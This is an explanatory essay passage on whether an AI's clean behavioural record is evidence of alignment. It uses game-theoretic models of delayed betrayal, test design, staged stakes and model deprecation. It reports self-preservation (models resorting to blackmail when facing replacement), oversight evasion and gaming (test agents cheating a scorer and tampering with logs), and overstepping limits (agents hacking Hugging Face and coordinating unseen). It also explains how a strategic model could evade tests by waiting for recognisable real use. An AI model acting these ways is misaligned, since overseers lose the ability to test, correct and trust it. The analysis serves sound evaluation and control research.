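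The argument depends mainly on the first step, which amounts to the claim that very few misaligned systems could have waited. If only 1% could, a clean record would reduce a 10% chance of misalignment to about 0.1%. The record would be much weaker evidence of alignment if many could.

The last step generalizes from particular models to the training process that produced them. There are few trials of that process, because a million clean conversations with one model count as one trial. If ten models from similar training had all turned out well, the exact version of the rule of three would put the chance of a bad model below 26%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic also monitors training and tests each new model, so it does not rely on this argument alone.

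Anthropic gave the argument from past models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. It also acknowledges that a model might conclude that it cannot risk being caught, and so do nothing suspicious for many months after release. Such a model's good conduct, even at high stakes, "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". Anthropic considers such behavior very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected intermediate failures to reveal the danger first.

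Anthropic's other evidence against hidden goals has a similar limit. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, it found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But those were Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

Use inside Anthropic provides a further record. The company argues that if a model undermined safety research often enough to matter, it would very probably have shown signs of this during the internal pilot, because researchers look closely at the quality of its work. But rare, mild underperformance could pass for ordinary error.

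The same pilot shows how poorly a record from one setting can predict conduct in another. Monitoring of training had shown some loosely similar behaviour, but Anthropic concedes that it did not know the model's level of risk when it first deployed it internally. The most worrying behaviour appeared in complex internal work, not in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic failed to predict this behaviour, but it appeared soon and in the open, so it is not evidence that the model was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

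Anthropic also writes that no critical part of its research relies on Claude without human review or other checks. It expects this to change as models become more reliable, which would weaken the protection those checks provide. In the models of Sobel and Axelrod, the high-stakes occasion comes from outside the game, but with an AI, the people who read the record may create that occasion by removing checks because the AI has behaved well.

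In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which appears over a broad range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It is less confident about the context-dependent kind, though it rates the expected harm as low. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or a chance to gain a lot. A player with a threshold rule would be misaligned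 in this context-dependent way.

He also questions whether there will be intermediate failures. A model clever enough to see the drawbacks of a risky act may hold off until well after it becomes able to carry it out, so misbehaviour could begin suddenly in a more capable model. Anthropic shares this concern but gives it less weight. They disagree about whether some models will be misaligned enough to try something serious but clumsy enough to fail. If such models come first, their failures will give developers warning, but if developers skip that stage, the clean records of earlier models will not be evidence that those models were aligned.

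### Unauthorised actions in the tests of 2026

Failures did come to light during tests in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR evaluates AI systems, and its team for the investigation included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheated results and even tried to tamper with logs.

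Other developers' models also acted without authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems, and a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The testers had deliberately run all these models without the usual cyber safeguards.

These incidents occurred in tests, outside the ordinary use in which safeguards are normally on. A clean record from ordinary use therefore did not cover the test conditions, just as a clean record of handling invoices does not cover control of all payments.

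METR's account of the July case, however, does not describe a timed betrayal. The agents were cheating within hours, and they targeted the test's scorer. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from models that only want reward on the task at hand, which may also deceive people or try to escape if that brings the reward. The July agents are more like the reward-seeking models, which have no reason to save their misconduct for later. Such a model's clean record on work without a score may still be a poor guide to how it behaves when there is one.

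In the floor calculation, systems that behave this way count as ones that slip, not ones that wait. Their conduct supports Anthropic's expectation that clumsy failures will come before skilful concealment, but it is weak evidence about how many systems would wait, because a system waiting successfully would not appear among the incidents. The shared message board also weakens the argument that separate copies cannot coordinate, since about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used it.

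The incidents also bear on the assumption that somebody notices when a record stops being clean. Mowshowitz points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company discovered the three intrusions only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. Until then, the record looked clean because nobody had checked it.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators of such incidents should ask, among other things, whether the agent deceived people, whether copies colluded, and whether it would have done something more severe in other circumstances. Logs can help answer the first two questions, but the log of the incident cannot settle the third because it concerns circumstances that never arose.

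## Changing the horizon or the stakes so that the record says more

The floor in the payments example exists because a misaligned system can wait for an occasion that it recognises and finds worth waiting for. The company can try to change those conditions by hiding which occasion counts, raising the stakes in steps, keeping them level, or altering how its dealings with the system end.

### Hiding which occasion counts

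In the adviser game, betrayal spread over light and heavy periods only if the adviser could not recognise the heavy one even while it was happening. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) build a testing method on the same idea in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. A developer runs a number of tests on an AI system that look exactly like the real task, then decides whether to deploy it. The system has *imperfect recall*, meaning it cannot remember earlier runs, which the developer can arrange by copying the system or resetting it to an earlier state. Because every run looks the same, the system has to behave well with the same probability in each.

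If the developer does not deploy the system, both get 0. Once it is deployed, a good act gives the developer *G* and a bad act gives −1. An aligned system has the same payoffs as the developer. A misaligned one gets *R* from a bad act and −1 from a good one, so it would rather not be deployed than behave well. Chen and colleagues chose this as the worst case.

Suppose the developer deploys only after *N* good results in *N* tests. A misaligned system that always behaves well passes but then earns −1, and one that never does fails the first test. If it behaves well with probability *p*, it passes with probability *pᴺ* and then earns *R* − (*R* + 1)*p* on average. It therefore maximises

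*pᴺ* × [*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

and the best choice is *p* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)].

The table applies this formula to a developer that gains 1 from a good act and loses 10 from a bad one. A misaligned system gains 9 from the bad act, and the prior chance of misalignment is 10%.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned system behaves well in each run | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that a system with a clean record is misaligned |
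|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

With more tests, any single run is more likely to be a test, so a misaligned system behaves better in each. But it also has to pass more of them, and Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing them all always falls. That chance has no floor in this case, because the system never behaves well more than 90% of the time. If it did, the system would lose from being deployed. Without tests, the developer would not deploy, because it would lose 0.1 on average. With ten tests, it expects to gain 0.89, compared with 0.90 if it could see the system's type.

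A developer with less to lose may prefer to deploy a misaligned system and restrain it. If the developer loses 1 instead of 10 from a bad act, it can set a pass mark just below 90%. With enough tests, a misaligned system then behaves well slightly more often than the pass mark requires and almost certainly passes. In deployment it behaves well about 90% of the time, so the developer gets 0.8 on average, compared with 0 for rejecting it. This works when *R* is greater than 1/*G*.

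The pass mark, unlike strict screening, depends on *commitment*, meaning that the developer can bind itself to the rule in advance. A developer that expected to profit even from a misaligned system would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the system would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, a misaligned system behaves well just often enough for the developer to break even by deploying it, which is half the time with the payoffs above. The paper's formulas then give a two-test procedure. The developer deploys after two good results, deploys 60% of the time after a good result followed by a bad one, and rejects the system if the first result is bad. It earns only as much as it would by identifying misaligned systems and rejecting them.

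The developer could also let the system remember its tests and hide only how many there will be. Suppose the developer draws a number from 0 to 99 at random and deploys the system after that many clean tests. A misaligned system does best to betray in the first run, because each run in which it behaves well has a small chance of being real use. The first run is real only 1% of the time, so the developer catches 99% of misaligned systems.

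However, when the developer draws a zero, its rule requires it to deploy an untested system at an expected loss, so it will break the rule unless something binds it. A misaligned system that reaches the last possible run also knows that this run is real, so backward induction starts again, as in the chain store game. The method works because the system does not know its own record. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests on a system that remembers them have no value to the developer.

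Testing can still work if the system has some evidence about whether it is being tested. Suppose the system sometimes observes something that makes real use more likely, but everything it might observe in use also has at least some fixed chance of occurring in a test. A misaligned system must betray after at least one kind of observation, and with enough tests the developer will see it do so. This may take many tests. If the system betrays only after something that occurs in one test in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a betrayal.

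### When some real occasions give themselves away

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025), a position paper that shares three authors with the previous work, collects older cases of conduct that changed after testing. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing. HP later issued a firmware update that made them reject those cartridges, starting several months after the update. In another case, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to eliminate fast replicators by measuring replication at set times. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except during the measurements. They did not plan this, so conduct can depend on a test without any scheming.

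The paper's main example is a coding assistant that can write secure code or deliberately vulnerable code. A company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it finds no vulnerable code, and then uses it 10,000 times. The prior chance of misalignment is 50%. If a misaligned assistant simply wrote vulnerable code 1% of the time, a clean set of tests would reduce that chance to less than one in 20,000.

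A strategic assistant chooses its own rate of inserting vulnerabilities. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real use, and gains 1 from each vulnerability in real use and nothing from secure code. Its best rate is one in 1,001. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time and, if it passes, leaves about ten vulnerabilities. A clean set of 1,000 tests therefore reduces the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

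More tests would not catch more such assistants. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant still passes 37% of the time, but it leaves only one vulnerability on average instead of ten. The result differs from the one in the table because this assistant loses nothing by behaving well. If it lost a hundredth of its gain from a vulnerability each time it wrote secure code in real use, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be about one in 57,000 under the formula. If it instead gained a thousandth as much from secure code as from a vulnerability, it would never write vulnerable code while it could not tell tests from use. The strength of a clean record as evidence can thus depend on a tiny difference in the system's payoffs, which the company cannot measure.

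Next, Kovařík and colleagues suppose that a run sometimes contains decisive evidence that it is a test or that it is real. The assistant has no memory of earlier runs. It writes secure code when it knows that it is in a test and vulnerable code when it knows that it is in use, so the open question is what it does in an unmarked run:

- **Real use often gives itself away.** An unmarked run is then probably a test. The assistant may behave well in all unmarked runs, pass every test, and betray only when it is certain. Extra tests reveal nothing.
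- **Tests often give themselves away.** An unmarked run is then probably real, and the assistant may decide to betray in it. A test that does not give itself away can catch it.

In the example with 1,000 tests, suppose the assistant can never recognise a test as a test. Its best plan is then to wait until it is certain that a use is real, provided at least one real use in 1,001 is recognisable as real. If one in a hundred is, the assistant passes every test and leaves 100 vulnerabilities. With 10,000 tests, one in 10,001 is enough. This is again a threshold rule, but the threshold is on how often the assistant can be certain that a use is real, not on the stakes.

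In 2026, some researchers also objected that the highest-stakes situations would cost too much to stage, so tests would leave out the occasions that matter most. The method also depends on recognising harm when it occurs. In a further version of the model, the assistant can do a lesser harm that the company cannot distinguish from good work, and a misaligned assistant then never behaves well. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from their simplest model that enough tests would make the harm as small as anyone likes.

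Rejection also has to matter to the system. Chen and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may be harder to discipline if it expects the developer to replace it with one with similar aims.

### Raising the stakes in steps

A developer, like anyone choosing an adviser, can also start with small decisions and move to larger ones. Whether this separates honest advisers from dishonest ones depends on how fast the stakes grow.

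In the adviser game, a dishonest adviser whom the receiver trusts completely earns this period's full weight and a quarter of every later weight if it lies now. If it waits one period, it earns nothing now, the full weight of the next period, and a quarter of every weight after that. Waiting is better if three quarters of the next period's weight is more than this period's weight, that is, if the stakes rise by more than a third.

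The table, newly calculated from the rules of the game, covers a receiver who is 80% confident that the adviser is honest and wants to move from a decision of weight 1 to one of weight 10. The weight grows by the same factor with each decision, and both sides know the schedule.

| Number of decisions | Growth from one to the next | Dishonest advisers that reach the last decision with a clean record | Belief in honesty before the last decision |
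|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | × 2.15 | 84% | 83% |
| 6 | × 1.58 | 52% | 89% |
| 8 | × 1.39 | 21% | 95% |
| 10 | × 1.29 | 0% | 100% |

With ten decisions, every dishonest adviser has lied by the fifth, when the weight is only 2.8, but with two decisions, none lies before the weight reaches 10. Small steps separate honest from dishonest advisers when there are ten decisions, but only postpone betrayal when there are two.

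The schedule also has to include every decision the adviser expects to face. If a decision of weight 100 is due after the ten decisions, no dishonest adviser lies during those ten, and the receiver's confidence that the adviser is honest stays at 80%. Small steps also fail if the small decisions, like the refunds in the earlier example, offer nothing a dishonest player wants.

The economist Joel Watson studied partnerships that start small when both partners may be unreliable. In his model, the partners agree on the stakes and each decides when, if ever, to betray. A bad partner gains from betrayal, which hurts the other and ends the partnership, while a good one prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners settle the whole path of the stakes in advance. The good and bad types then separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however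 pessimistic they are about each other at first, because even a very likely betrayal does little damage if the first stakes are small enough.

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, finds that the types separate more slowly than under commitment when the partners can renegotiate and the equilibrium path must be one they will not want to change later. The stakes rise and the types separate faster if both partners have doubts about each other than if only one does, probably because a bad partner who waits risks being betrayed first.

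Laboratory evidence supports raising the stakes modestly. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Starting Small*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. Their theory favours a second round somewhat larger than the first, because some people cooperate only if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. According to Atakan and colleagues, the participants did choose to start small, which earned them the most.

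Atakan and colleagues (2020) recommend rising stakes for almost the opposite purpose, in a model where the receiver may have a hidden bias *b*. The adviser does not want to expose a biased receiver early, because he could then no longer communicate with her, and he does better while she pretends to be unbiased. With two decisions, a bias of 1 and a 60% chance that the receiver is biased, their formulas give the adviser an expected loss of 0.56, compared with 0.75 if he learned her type at the start.

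Stakes that grow steeply therefore suit someone who wants good conduct for as long as possible and accepts a betrayal at the end. Stakes that grow slowly enough to make early betrayal tempting suit someone who needs to know the other side's type before a decision that must not go wrong. When the bias *b* is below one half, the growth factor of 4*b*² in the model of Atakan and colleagues is below 1, so the best plan in that model is to take the largest decision first.

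### Keeping the stakes level

If all occasions are equally important, a dishonest player has no reason to wait for a particular one. In a note on treaties, Axelrod says that negotiators can sometimes arrange the stages so that the stakes are roughly uniform, and then neither side ever has a reason to surprise the other by breaking the treaty. His examples are staged troop withdrawals and some staged arms-control agreements.

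Suppose two countries agree to withdraw from a border in ten equal stages. Each stage that both complete is worth 5 to each. A country that stays put while the other withdraws gets 10 from that stage, but the treaty then ends. Cheating gains a country 5 at once but loses it 5 for each remaining stage, so it is worthwhile only in the last stage. If the countries withdrew in a single step, cheating would gain 50.

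Splitting the stakes equally across ten stages limits the damage from a betrayal in the last stage to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, but it does not remove the reason for the betrayal, because no stage follows. If both sides reason back from the last stage, they may not trust each other in the ninth either, and cooperation can begin to unravel as it does in the chain store game.

Axelrod and Iliev's attacker and the dishonest adviser earn nothing from good conduct, and both act early when the stakes are constant. Constant stakes therefore keep a partner who profits from the relationship honest for longer, but make one who does not profit show its type sooner.

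A company could apply this to the payments agent by capping each payment, but it also has to keep the total amount at risk between checks constant, because 10,000 payments of 100 euros in one night add up to a million. Copies of the same model that act together count as one player, and several small permissions that a system could combine count as one permission.

Levelling the stakes requires control over what the other side's decisions can affect. A hospital, for example, cannot divide an emergency operation into ten equal parts, and a government does not choose when a crisis will come.

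### Altering the end

A dishonest player can also wait until the last period to betray. One remedy is to end the dealings at random, so that no one knows in advance which period is the last. As in the adviser game, this also makes a dishonest adviser betray sooner, which helps someone who wants to learn the adviser's type.

Random replacement has to be frequent to have much effect. Suppose a receiver is 90% confident in an adviser, and a decision of weight 10 is due in ten weeks. A dishonest adviser that can lie now at weight 1 will wait if the later decision has an effective weight of at least 1.8. With random replacement, the effective weight is 10 multiplied by the chance that the adviser is still there in ten weeks. To push it below 1.8, the receiver needs about a 16% chance of replacing the adviser each week, so advisers would serve about six weeks on average.

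The other remedy is to make the end less worth resisting. In tests, some AI models resorted to blackmail when told that their developer was about to replace them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) respond to this kind of behaviour. The company promised to keep the *weights*, the trained parameters that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about later models, without promising to act on them.

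Anthropic gives several reasons for its promise to keep the weights, including users' attachment to models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. The one that bears on the timing of betrayal is that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In those fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and acted worse only when it had no such option. Anthropic is also trying to train models to respond better to these situations, and it calls the promise a "small and low-cost first step".

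The company has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. This was the first retirement to go through the full process. In February, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users could still use the model on the company's website and that others could apply for API access. It also gave the model a newsletter, because Opus 3 had asked in its retirement interviews for a way to share its reflections. The company did not promise the same for every later model.

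In terms of the games, storing a model's weights turns a final period into one that might have a successor. How much this changes depends on what a misaligned system wants. If it only wants to avoid deletion, the promise to keep its weights removes most of its reason to resist retirement. If it wants to bring something about in the world, a stored copy does not help it, and retirement remains a loss. Keeping the weights also does not resolve a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, which was the other trigger in the blackmail experiment.

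The promise also works only if the system believes it. Anthropic admits that a model's answers in a retirement interview may depend on whether it thinks the interview is genuine and how much it trusts the company. Neither announcement includes a test of whether models that know about the commitments behave better when they face replacement.

Even if the promise works perfectly, it does not make a clean record more informative. A system that would have betrayed its users to avoid deletion now has less reason to do so, so it behaves more like an aligned one. This prevents harm near the end, but it gives the developer fewer chances to discover the system's type.

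### What each lever costs

Hidden tests take a lot of work to build because each one has to resemble real work. Chen and colleagues say a task is suitable if the developer can simulate it, its result matters to the system's goals only in real use, and somebody can judge the result in the test. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but a plan that takes months to carry out is hard to simulate and to judge. They suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the least suitable.

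The system also must not remember its earlier runs in real use, or it would know that the tests were over. An agent that cannot remember yesterday's invoices is less useful and may pay some twice. Chen and colleagues add that if AI systems turn out to have welfare, it may be wrong to run them repeatedly with altered memories.

Starting with low stakes takes time. In the schedule with ten decisions, the receiver has to make nine before it reaches the one it cares about, and an honest adviser does less valuable work in the meantime. The receiver also has to accept some lies, since the method works by making lying attractive while the weight is low. A receiver that cannot tolerate a lie even at weight 1 cannot use the method.

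Keeping the stakes level gives up the advantages of large transactions. Withdrawing troops from a border in ten small steps leaves some of them there longer than withdrawing them all at once. An agent with a cap on its payments has to pass large invoices to a person, so the company loses the agent's help where it would save the most work. A company that trusts its agent more each year will be tempted to raise the cap, but doing so brings back the chance for a large betrayal that the cap was meant to remove.

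Random replacement discards good advisers along with bad ones. At 16% a week, about 82% of honest advisers would be gone before the large decision, and their successors would begin without a record. Storing a retired model costs much less than keeping it in service. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number.
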